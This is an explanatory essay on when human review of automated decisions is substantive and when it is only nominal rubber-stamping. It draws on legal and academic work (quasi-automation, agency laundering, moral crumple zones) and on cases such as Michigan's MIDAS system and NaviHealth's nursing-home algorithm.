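# Nominal and substantive human oversight of automated decisions

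## What human review of an automated decision is, and when it is only nominal

In human review of an automated decision, a person (the reviewer) approves, changes or rejects what a computer system has decided or recommended about a particular case. Employers use it when software scores job applicants, border police when software picks out passengers to search, and social media companies when software flags a post for removal. Oversight is substantive when the reviewer changes outcomes when there is good reason to. It is nominal when the review formally exists but would leave outcomes the same whether the system was right or wrong.

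*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from hiring. An employer's software analyses applicants' answers to a set of questions and marks each applicant red, amber or green. A hiring manager can see both the colours and the answers, and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which means approving the software's output without judging whether it is right.

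Formally, the manager made every decision, since no rejection went out without the manager's click and the manager was free to click the other button. But suppose the software misjudged a good applicant and marked them red. The manager would glance at the mark and reject them, though if the software had marked them green, the manager would have read their answers properly. For applicants marked red, the software's mark therefore determined the outcome.

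### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner named this arrangement quasi-automation, meaning an otherwise automated process that includes people only as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism". His concern was partly legal. European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, which are decisions about a person with no meaningful human involvement, and a company can try to escape the restriction by adding a person to the process. Wagner works through three cases, some more convincing than others.

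The first case is the self-driving car whose human driver must take over when something goes wrong. Wagner cites studies in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to take basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to take adequate control, so a driver can do little in an emergency that leaves less than 10 seconds. Drivers also struggle to anticipate the software's mistakes, because software tends to misidentify objects, whereas people tend to lose concentration. Wagner concludes that the driver is there to reassure the public and so that somebody can be held legally liable. The timing evidence is direct, but a driver supervises a continuous activity rather than reviewing decisions one at a time.

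At the border, software combines airline booking data (passenger name records) with other information, such as social media data bought from private companies, to estimate how likely each passenger is to belong to some group of criminals. Officers choose the probability at which they will act, and in theory they may ignore any particular result, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow every lead. Frontex, the EU border agency, gives guards an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Police also use each search to test the system, so a search that finds nothing is still useful to them. Officers can adjust the software afterwards, for instance by adding a variable for tickets paid in cash, but that comes too late for the passenger they have just searched. The evidence here is thinner, because the 12-second average is for ordinary border checks and the claim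 that officers follow every lead rests largely on Wagner's conversations with people who know these systems.

Wagner's last case is Facebook's outsourced content moderation. Badly paid moderators have a few seconds for each item. Software selects the complaints they see, taking into account the number of users who complained and whether the media has noticed. Other software checks their answers for consistency. Wagner accepts that moderators may do work that machines could not yet do, but suspects that part of their job is to give the impression that humans are in charge.

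Wagner then proposes seven criteria. A process is more likely to be quasi-automated the less time reviewers have, the less qualified they are for the task, the less support they get with work that is often disturbing, and the more they must adapt to the system instead of the system serving them. Reviewers also need all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision, and they should use that authority regularly. The last criterion is liability. The more legal liability a reviewer carries for failure, the more likely it is that the organisation keeps them there to take the blame. *Humans in the loop*, an editorial by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), includes much the same questions about options, data, time, accountability and liability.

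These criteria are better as warning signs than as a test, because Wagner sets no thresholds and does not say how to weigh the criteria against each other. Liability gives some indication of why an organisation wants a person in the process, but a doctor who checks a diagnostic tool may carry heavy liability and still overrule the tool whenever it errs. How often a reviewer should disagree with the machine depends on how good the machine is. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a reviewer who approves most outputs unchanged may be working with a strong model or may be approving them without really checking.

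### Apparent and actual involvement

In all of Wagner's cases, a person seems to have more control than they do. The opposite happens too. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish whether a human is "in the loop" from whether one appears to be. On their definition, a human is in the loop if a machine does the initial sorting and a person then has some meaningful influence over particular cases. That influence may be the power to override the machine, or only to move a case up the queue. The people who design and program the system do not count, however much they shaped it, because they do not deal with individual cases.

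The appearance of human control over a decision often matches the reality, as in a traditional court, where a judge visibly decides, or a lottery, where nobody does. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues are more interested in two kinds of mismatch. They call one "skeuomorphic humanity", in which a human appears to be in control but is not. The term comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature kept as ornament, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The category includes a chatbot that passes for a person, and a clerk at a motor vehicle office who explains that an insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions, but has no power over the outcome. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues equate this category with Wagner's quasi-automation, but theirs is wider because it includes chatbots, which have no human behind them.

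The other mismatch is "faux automation", in which a system looks automatic but people do much of the work out of sight. The expense-report app Expensify used human workers to transcribe receipts that its customers thought a machine was reading. Google's telephone assistant Duplex had both mismatches. It sounded human to the people it called, but humans started about 25 percent of its calls and stepped into about 15 percent of those the software started.

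Both mismatches mislead people. Someone who pleads with the powerless clerk wastes an appeal, and someone who blames an algorithm for a human reviewer's mistake demands the wrong fix. In content moderation, it can be hard to tell which mismatch is present. Wagner treats moderators as close to rubber stamps, while Brennan-Marquez and colleagues classify the same kind of work as faux automation, because moderators interpret words and images that the software could not. Which view is right depends on how much moderators' decisions vary with the content they review, and neither article gives figures on that.

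The label "human in the loop" does not establish that human review is substantive. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare loose use of the label to greenwashing. They recommend asking, whenever the claim is made, what effect the human is supposed to have and what evidence there is of that effect.

### What a reviewer needs in order to have an effect

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account. It takes the purpose of oversight to be mainly the reduction of risk, and sets out four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet to reduce risk reliably.

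- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A "pseudo-option" does not qualify. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the reviewer's actions by default.
- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect.
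- **Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. A severely sleep-deprived reviewer lacks it. So does one whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

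Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This explains what is wrong with the position of Wagner's driver, who, in an emergency too quick to react to, is legally liable but lacks the causal power that moral responsibility requires.

People more commonly ask that a reviewer have authority, information, time, competence and independence, which correspond to the four conditions, though not one to one. Authority is a form of causal power, and information supplies epistemic access. Time matters mostly for epistemic access, because a reviewer with a few seconds cannot learn enough. In extreme cases it also matters for causal power, because the chance to override passes before the reviewer can act. Competence is deliberately not one of the four conditions, because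 it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which they already cover. Sterz and colleagues doubt that anyone could be effective without it.

Independence is the hardest to match to a single condition. A reviewer who sees the machine's score before forming a view tends to notice the facts that agree with it, which undermines epistemic access. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, can also weaken self-control and intentions. A reviewer may also have a second role that conflicts with the first. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who is supposed to correct unfairness but also to invite only the best candidates, when correcting the unfairness requires inviting people who look less suitable.

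Kasneci and Kasneci give a similar list for what they call "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives.

The hiring manager in the opening example already has causal power, so more authority would not help, and nothing suggests a lack of self-control. The applicants' answers are available, but epistemic access means knowing enough, and a manager who has only glanced at the red applications does not know what is in them. The manager's intentions may also be part of the problem, if the aim is to fill a shortlist and the green applications are enough to fill it.

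### The four possible results of a review

The conditions describe what a reviewer is able and willing to do. Whether review changes outcomes is a separate question that can be quantified. In each case, the machine's output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either agrees with it or overrides it, so there are four possible results. The formulas in the table give shares of all cases.

| | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer overrides |
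|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Correct output stands: (1 − e)(1 − f) | False override: (1 − e)f |
| **Machine wrong** | Error goes through: e(1 − c) | Error caught: ec |

Here e is the machine error rate, the share of all cases in which the output is wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. All three rates depend on a standard for the correct output, which is open to dispute in fields such as hiring. When more than two decisions are possible, a reviewer who catches an error may still replace it with another wrong answer.

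A pure rubber stamp has a catch rate (c) and a false override rate (f) of zero. For a reviewer who overrides one case in twenty at random, both rates are 5 percent. This reviewer changes outcomes and would look active in the records, but the changes are unrelated to whether the machine was right. Substantive oversight needs a catch rate well above the false override rate.

There is no general threshold at which review becomes substantive, and "nominal" and "substantive" are best understood as ends of a scale. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and use "effective" to mean effective enough for the setting.

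A single process can also include both substantive and nominal review. Suppose that the hiring software, simplified to two verdicts, recommends advancing 200 of 1,000 applicants and rejecting 800. It is wrong about 40 of the 200, who are unsuitable, and 60 of the 800, who are suitable, so e is 10 percent. The manager studies the 200 and removes 30 of the 40 unsuitable applicants, along with 8 of the 160 suitable ones by mistake. She then approves the 800 rejections without studying them, so all 60 suitable applicants in that group stay rejected. Over the whole process, c is 30 percent and f is just under 1 percent. But c is 75 percent among the applicants the software recommended and zero among those it rejected, so the overall figure describes neither group.

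*Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on how European law applies to multi-stage decisions, calls this "selective automation on subsets of data subjects" and notes that it can occur even where human input is generally adequate. The ICO often saw signs of this practice among the employers it spoke to, whose hiring managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

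## What human review is for

Catch rates and false override rates measure a reviewer's effect on outcomes, but organisations and lawmakers also want human review for other reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in a law review article also called *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles a person might play in an automated process. They complain that policymakers who insist on a human rarely say which role they mean, which makes it impossible to judge whether the human is useful.

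Four of the roles concern what an organisation owes the people it makes decisions about: correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting dignity and keeping someone answerable. The others serve different purposes. A pilot who takes over from a failed autopilot makes the system more resilient, and a trader who must approve every automated trade slows trading down. A person may also link the system to its users, keep a job that automation threatens, or be there only to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve this last role.

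### One refused application, reviewed twice

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check, which gathered data from the web, had mistakenly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

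A review of that refusal might have gone two other ways. In the silent correction, a reviewer spots the mistake, deletes the flag and lets the system send a standard approval. Taylor gets her housing aid but never learns what went wrong or that anyone looked at her file. In the mistaken hearing, a reviewer with full power to reverse the refusal meets Taylor, listens to her and rechecks the report, but wrongly concludes that it is accurate. The reviewer upholds the refusal in a signed letter that explains why and names the record behind it.

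| Purpose | What the reviewer must do | Silent correction | Mistaken hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Tell wrong outputs from right ones and change the wrong ones | Yes | No |
| Giving reasons | Understand the grounds for the decision and state grounds they would defend | No | Yes |
| Respecting dignity | Consider the person's own account as something that could change the result | No | Yes |
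| Keeping someone answerable | Control the decision and be open to questions about it afterwards | No | Yes |

Most applicants would prefer the silent correction because it comes with housing. But the letter gives Taylor something to dispute and someone to dispute it with, while the silent correction would leave her no better prepared if another agency's software flagged her next year.

A reviewer can serve three of the purposes without ever changing an outcome. If every refusal that reached the reviewer were right, applicants could still get a hearing, an explanation and the name of someone responsible for the decision. But the reviewer must be willing and able to reverse a refusal if an applicant gives good reason to.

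### Correcting errors

Crootof and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correction. The machine may have a fact wrong, as it did about Taylor. It may give an answer that suits most people but not this one. For example, software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion, which a Jehovah's Witness would refuse. Or its answer may fit the data it learned from but reflect a bias that society rejects.

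Michigan's experience illustrates the danger of leaving reviewers out. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. It then charged people with fraud and, if they did not respond, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

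The error rate was lower with human review, at 44 percent rather than 93, but the difference does not measure what the reviewers achieved, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44 percent is also still terrible for fraud findings.

Since 1951, engineers have drawn up lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." The lists contain some truth, but automation also changes the human's job, sometimes into one that people do badly, such as staying alert for rare failures. Adding a person to an automated system therefore may not combine the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap," after the lists, for the mistake of assuming that it will.

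### Individual justice

The transfusion example raises a harder question about what counts as an error, because the software's estimate may be right for patients in general. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A system that learns from past cases generalises by design, so training it on more cases would not help.

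*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects justice in the particular case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, with Aristotle's view that some matters of human behaviour do not allow correct general statements. A reviewer can serve this kind of justice by looking at information that the algorithm ignores and by weighing mitigating circumstances. For example, a claimant might miss a deadline because she was in hospital. If the rule makes no exception for illness, software that refuses her claim has applied the rule correctly, but a reviewer may still have good reason to allow it.

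This makes review harder to measure. The reviewer who helps the hospital patient has made a false override if the correct output is whatever the rule requires, but has caught an error if it is whatever is fair to the patient. An organisation that scores its reviewers only against the rule will record individual justice as a mistake.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees a direct conflict between predictive algorithms in court and the law's commitment to individualised justice, because the algorithms' authority rests on facts about populations. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) separates the reasons for wanting a human judge more carefully. People may want someone who can override a rule when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. They may also think human judgement is morally superior and more legitimate in itself. Better data would reduce the need for overrides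 but would not satisfy someone who thinks a human ought to decide.

That preference may result in more crime. The same paper cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that a model trained on bail data could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq concludes that nothing, including accuracy and individual justice, justifies a general right to a human decision. Since people design and train every automated decision system, all of them would already satisfy a right to human involvement at any stage. Huq therefore takes the right to mean human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person, and reads the European restriction on solely automated decisions the same way.

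Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks either could do, and that a reviewer will add new errors while removing old ones. One of his examples is US federal sentencing, where binding guidelines worked as a simple algorithm until 2005. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion, the differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

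Huq also doubts that limiting review to people whom the machine has refused would work, because not everyone who appeals will have been wrongly refused, as Catherine Taylor was. Wealth and social class will affect who appeals, and some applicants whom the machine rightly refused (Huq calls them Elizabeth Taylors) will persuade the reviewer, perhaps taking aid from people who need it more. Many legal rules also allow only a fixed list of facts to count, so nothing else an applicant says can affect the result. Huq would rather spend the effort on testing the whole system, and suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

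This is a good argument against relying on reviewers to reduce total errors when the machine is already accurate, but it is a less convincing answer to Taylor. An audit might find that a system wrongly refuses 2 percent of applicants but not identify them, and Huq acknowledges that agencies may have financial reasons to leave bad records uncorrected. He replies that the law already tolerates some wrongful convictions, so what matters is whether the system was flawed, rather than whether it made a mistake about Taylor. But courts still hear appeals against individual convictions, even though they tolerate some risk of error.

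Huq is also closer to Binns than he first appears. He accepts that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, and whether illness excuses a missed deadline is surely such a decision.

Huq also concedes that penalties based only on statistics about similar people will not deter anyone, because honesty does not protect people from them. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but would make the same bet if it were not. A friend who looks at the screen would see the difference. A fraud score that reflects only how often similar people cheat is like the bet, because it would be the same whether or not this claimant had cheated. Huq thinks such evidence is acceptable for predictions, which are most of what governments use machine learning for. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest,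 so the lack of it gives the individual no ground for complaint, though an honest claimant accused of fraud might disagree.

### Reasons that someone stands behind

People who lose a job or a parole hearing need reasons to decide whether to accept the decision or how to contest it. Crootof and colleagues say that a reviewer should ideally understand and explain the algorithm's grounds, as French administrative law requires. Otherwise the reviewer is only inventing a justification after the fact.

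An invented justification may still persuade people. In a 2021 study, a legal decision seemed less legitimate to people the more AI was involved in it, which suggests that adding a human could make a decision look better whatever the quality of the reasons. However, the source of the data mattered far more than the degree of AI involvement.

Huq is sceptical here too, arguing that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that an algorithm's designers have already put reasons into it by choosing its goals and data. Those choices may explain why a certain kind of record disqualifies an applicant, but not why the authority believed a false report about Taylor.

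Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that writing on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Ji's central question is whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. The silent correction does not meet that standard, even though the reviewer's judgement was perfect.

### Dignity and the token human

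The argument from dignity is that an automated decision treats a person as an object, reducing them to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow". Some of the people affected share this worry. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experimental studies of how people judge the justice of automated decisions and found concerns about indignity, arbitrariness and generalisation.

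Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument. In the strong version, the mere presence of a human makes a decision more humane. In the weak version, the human has to do something for the person affected, such as take account of their circumstances or let them contest the result. Scholars have offered surprisingly little defence of the strong version. Koulu (2020) observes in *Human Control over Automation* that legal scholars often treat the human element as indispensable in itself without explaining why at any length.

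Huq denies that human decisions are reliably more dignified than automated ones. A welfare applicant may have to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may be hurried or prejudiced, and might prefer a machine that does not judge. Huq cites users of the therapy chatbot Woebot, who find it easier to talk to for that reason. The comparison is suggestive at best, since people choose to confide in Woebot and it cannot refuse them housing.

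A token human reviewer is harder to defend. Suppose the official who meets Taylor cannot change the refusal but does not tell her so. On the strong version of the argument, she has still received some respect. But she has appealed to someone who could not help her, and she goes home believing that a person considered her story and rejected it. A notice stating that a computer had refused her would have been more impersonal, but she would have known how the decision was made.

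The pretence of human review also helps the authority. Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm those algorithms cause.

So a token human whom the authority passes off as a decision-maker is worse than open automation. Open automation is only more honest, which does not make it respectful. The objection does not apply to an official who admits to having no say, listens anyway and helps Taylor find someone who does. The weak version of the dignity argument still holds, because it requires a reviewer whose mind Taylor could change.

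### Keeping someone answerable

Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Organisations can also blame reviewers who have none of these. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash and protects the driver. Similarly, the reviewer takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

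One of Crootof and colleagues' examples is the collision of the US Navy destroyer *McCain*. The ship had touchscreen controls that could pass steering from one station to another. The notice showing which station was steering was in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control, and the ship turned unexpectedly. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. Nobody who developed or deployed the technology is known to have faced consequences.

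A benefits officer with a few seconds per file could be blamed in much the same way as the captain, although the captain was not reviewing individual decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without "scapegoating". *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article on liability for AI products, proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

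Someone can also avoid responsibility for a decision without anyone else taking the blame. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject, phlogiston studies, without facing the people who teach it. The chair picks committee members who already want the subject gone and gives them the decision. When the phlogiston specialists complain, the chair says it was the committee's decision.

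For Rubel and colleagues, to be morally responsible for something is to be open to demands for an account of it, meaning one's actual reasons and intentions. The chair has dodged that demand. They call this agency laundering and define it by five conditions, which a housing authority would meet as follows:

1. The authority is morally responsible for decisions about housing aid.
2. It gives some other process, person or body a causal part in those decisions.
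3. It attributes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other party does.
4. In doing so, it obscures how far its own actions produced the results.
5. It therefore fails to account adequately for decisions that are its responsibility.

The fifth condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. A chair who expects the same result, but appoints the committee because they believe the department should be governed democratically, has nothing further to explain.

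Rubel and colleagues apply the idea of agency laundering mainly to automated systems. When ProPublica revealed in 2017 that advertisers on Facebook could target anti-Semitic categories of users, Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories. But their definition also allows the other party to be a person, so an organisation could launder its agency through a reviewer. It could choose the software, set the cut-off score and give the reviewer ten seconds per file, then tell applicants that a trained officer had considered each case.

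### Who feels responsible when a drone crashes

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how decision support affects people's sense of their own responsibility. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty, for instance in bad weather, a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

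A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

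Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash and for understanding it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four and six actions. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI's developer. The paper is inconsistent about how responsible participants held the AI itself. Its abstract reports no change, but its results show a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

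The single-action group also made more correct decisions, as expected, since the only available action was the right one. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, the support improved performance only when people could do nothing except confirm or refuse, and they almost never refused.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But participants rated their responsibility for a crash that no available action could have prevented. Those with two or more actions to choose from still felt more responsible than those with one, perhaps because their choices had mattered in the nine earlier flights.

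The participants were novices in a simulation with no real consequences, and a single statement about being "responsible" does not distinguish causing a crash from deserving blame for it. The result is still relevant to moral crumple zones. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will offer pseudo-choices, and people given several buttons may accept blame for an outcome that none of the buttons could have changed. A reviewer's sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that they had any control.

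## Authority: whether the reviewer can change the outcome

A reviewer has authority over a case if their decision determines what happens to the person concerned. Job descriptions usually grant this power, but whether the reviewer has it in practice depends on what happens when they disagree with the machine.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two causal positions a person can hold in an automated process. In the constitutive position, the person works like a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. In the corrective position, the person works like a switch, because the process produces decisions by itself but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They reserve "human in the loop" for the constitutive position and call a person in the corrective position a "human on the loop".

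The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto is clearest when the person does nothing. If a benefits officer must approve every refusal and goes home sick, no refusals go out. If the officer instead has an hour to veto each refusal, they all go out. A well-known scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second were just slightly more automated. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role is different in kind.

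A gate may not stop wrong decisions, even though it sounds like the stronger safeguard. A mandatory signature is a gate however routine it becomes, because the definition only compares signing with not signing. It does not require that the reviewer would refuse to sign a wrong decision. Suppose an officer signs 400 refusals a day without reading them. The letters could not go out without the signature, but the officer's judgment has no effect on them, and software that signed automatically would have produced the same 400 letters.

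Baum and Laux therefore do not count this officer as an overseer. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the process consciously and to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks. They classify oversight as a corrective role, but they allow one person to both make decisions and oversee them, as a loan officer who reads every file before signing it might. The power to intervene can also be valuable when nobody uses it, because someone who watches closely and rightly leaves every output alone would have stopped a defective one.

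A decision may require a reviewer's signature and still leave the reviewer very little choice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* models the process as a computation that pauses to query a person. A query is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and halting with no output does not count as a different output. A driver who can only take or ignore a route planner's single suggestion never answers a real query, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. A driver who picks one of several routes answers one real query, and one who answers questions about the trip while the software plans it may answer many.

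According to the paper, the power to stop a process can be crucial for safety, and for some decisions it is enough. An officer who refuses to sign a mistaken fraud charge protects the claimant, because no charge is the right result. But if the mistake is a denial of benefits, withholding the signature still leaves the claimant with no decision and no money.

### How formal authority fails

Some of the options given to reviewers have no effect on the outcome. A caseworker might send a doubtful refusal for "further review", only for the same software to reassess it using the same data. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes this as an "all roads lead to Rome" scenario, in which the process takes a different path but reaches the same output. Sterz and colleagues distinguish such pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as pressing the stop button for fun and halting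 a production line. Engineers can repair a button that does nothing, but if staff avoid a working button because of the consequences of pressing it, the organisation has to change those consequences.

A reviewer also cannot change the outcome of a case she never sees. *Is That Your Final Decision?* notes that automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes despite human input. In the earlier hiring example, the software wrongly recommended 40 applicants and wrongly rejected 60. If the manager receives only the recommended applicants, she sees just 40 of the 100 errors and can catch at most 40 percent of them. The catch rate is the share of errors that reach the reviewer multiplied by the share of those that she overrides. If the manager again overrides 30 of the 40, her catch rate is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 percent. Her rate was also 30 percent when she received the rejections and approved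 them unread, but then she could have raised it by reading them.

Public bodies sometimes defend software that sorts cases by saying that it does not decide them. *When is a decision automated?* reports that the UK Home Office described its visa streaming tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020 the Home Office promised to stop using the tool, before a court could hear a challenge to it. The Home Office has given a similar account of IPIC, software that recommends which immigration case staff should consider next and what action to take. In a statement that the ICO quotes, it says staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. If that is right, staff have authority over the recommendations they receive. But business rules, which managers can refine, determine which records come up and in what order, and staff have no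 recommendation to reject when the rules leave a record out.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that a filter could also help reviewers by setting aside job applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving fewer cases to examine. Someone then needs the power to inspect the cases it removes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, recommends recording who can scrutinise an assessment and what triggers action, although it did not test how well reviewers perform.

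An organisation can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Suppose a reviewer has eight minutes per case and can agree with one click, but must write a ten-minute report after each override. The report alone then takes longer than the time allowed for a case. Sterz and colleagues add that reviewers may let an output stand if they know they must report an override and expect to have no good explanation for it. They offer no data for this possibility, and note that having to explain oneself can also make people more attentive. Written reasons are useful to the person affected, so instead of abolishing them, an organisation could require equally full reasons for a random sample of agreements.

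Review may also come too late. Baum and Laux judge this by whether the reviewer can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Staff who check a day's decisions in one batch before releasing any can still change each one, but if they check the logs after release, they can only improve later decisions.

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old American with a shattered shoulder, got a review of her insurer's decision to stop paying for her nursing home care only after the payments had ended. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, describe how an algorithm called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave the home in 16.6 days. The algorithm came from NaviHealth, a company that manages such care for insurers. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom alone. More than a year later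 a federal judge found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. The ruling came too late to keep her from spending her life savings and enrolling in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

Even a timely override may not last. Gary Bent was in a nursing facility after brain surgery when NaviHealth began denying payment in July 2022. His wife appealed to an outside contractor that settles Medicare disputes, and won twice. A few days after the second win, NaviHealth issued a third denial, and this time she lost. The contractor could overturn each denial but could not prevent the next. A superior who has studied the case may be right to overrule a reviewer, so a reversal does not always mean that oversight is nominal. But if the superior restores the machine's answer without studying the case, the first reviewer's judgement has had no effect.

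### Permission to override and willingness to do it

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. It acknowledges that oversight also depends on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in its definition of authority, which requires that overriding an output not harm the careers of reviewers who are measured by how many cases they get through. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly want organisations to test whether reviewers have enough protection to exercise independent judgement.

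A reviewer with full permission to override may still approve everything, for different reasons. A reviewer who does not care whether the outputs are right lacks fitting intentions. A reviewer who wants to override but expects to lose her job for it has fitting intentions, and her option to override is real but unattractive. It is less clear whether she has self-control. Sterz and colleagues hold that a dull enough job can deprive a normal person of self-control. If so, a threat that most people would give in to can do the same, even if a few reviewers would resist. The threat may eventually change her intentions too, if meeting the target becomes what she wants.

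Even without any threat, reviewers can become less willing to override outputs. In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to understand their role clearly and contribute something meaningful. The workshops collected opinions and designs for better interfaces, so they did not measure how much frustration reduces overriding. Frustration might even increase overriding, since Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

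### A nursing home stay, step by step

Ross and Herman also obtained internal documents from NaviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, and interviewed former employees. Case managers, some of them experienced therapists, assembled each patient's records, ran the algorithm and recommended more care or a denial. A physician reviewer made the final decision. In 2021, staff complained that the company was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which traditional Medicare treats as a skilled service.

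Suppose such a patient needs five more days of antibiotics when the predicted discharge date arrives. Human review has real authority over that date only if all of the following are possible.

1. The case manager can treat the predicted date as one piece of evidence among others. NaviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date. If a nurse objected that a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document suggested replying that the projection already reflected similar patients, and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?"
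2. She can recommend a longer stay without endangering her job. In 2023 the company's target was to keep total stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's prediction. Ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could therefore stay for 101. If this patient stayed five days longer, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early. Former staff said that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly sought extensions needed retraining. One case manager, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing goals that included this target, and for late paperwork.
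3. The physician reads her recommendation and is free to accept it. When staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing."
4. The physician's approval takes effect before the patient has to leave or start paying. An appeal that succeeds months later can refund the bill, but it cannot provide treatment that the patient has already gone without.
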